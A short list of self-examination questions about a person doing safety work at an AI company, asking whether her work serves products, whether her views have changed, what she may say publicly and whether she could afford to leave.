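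- If her work succeeds, who will use it first, and would the company still want it if it didn't improve a product?
- How much of the work could she do elsewhere, with the best open-weight model and a modest budget?
- Is she there to learn or to contribute? If she is there to learn, when will she stop, and has she avoided telling people that the work makes AI safer?
- Can she name one decision at the company that went differently because of her?
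- Which of her views about the danger have changed since she joined, and what argument or evidence changed each one?
- What may she say in public now, and what will she be free to say after she leaves?
- Could she afford to resign next month and lose any shares she has not yet earned?
- What would the company have to do for her to leave, and has it done any of those things already?
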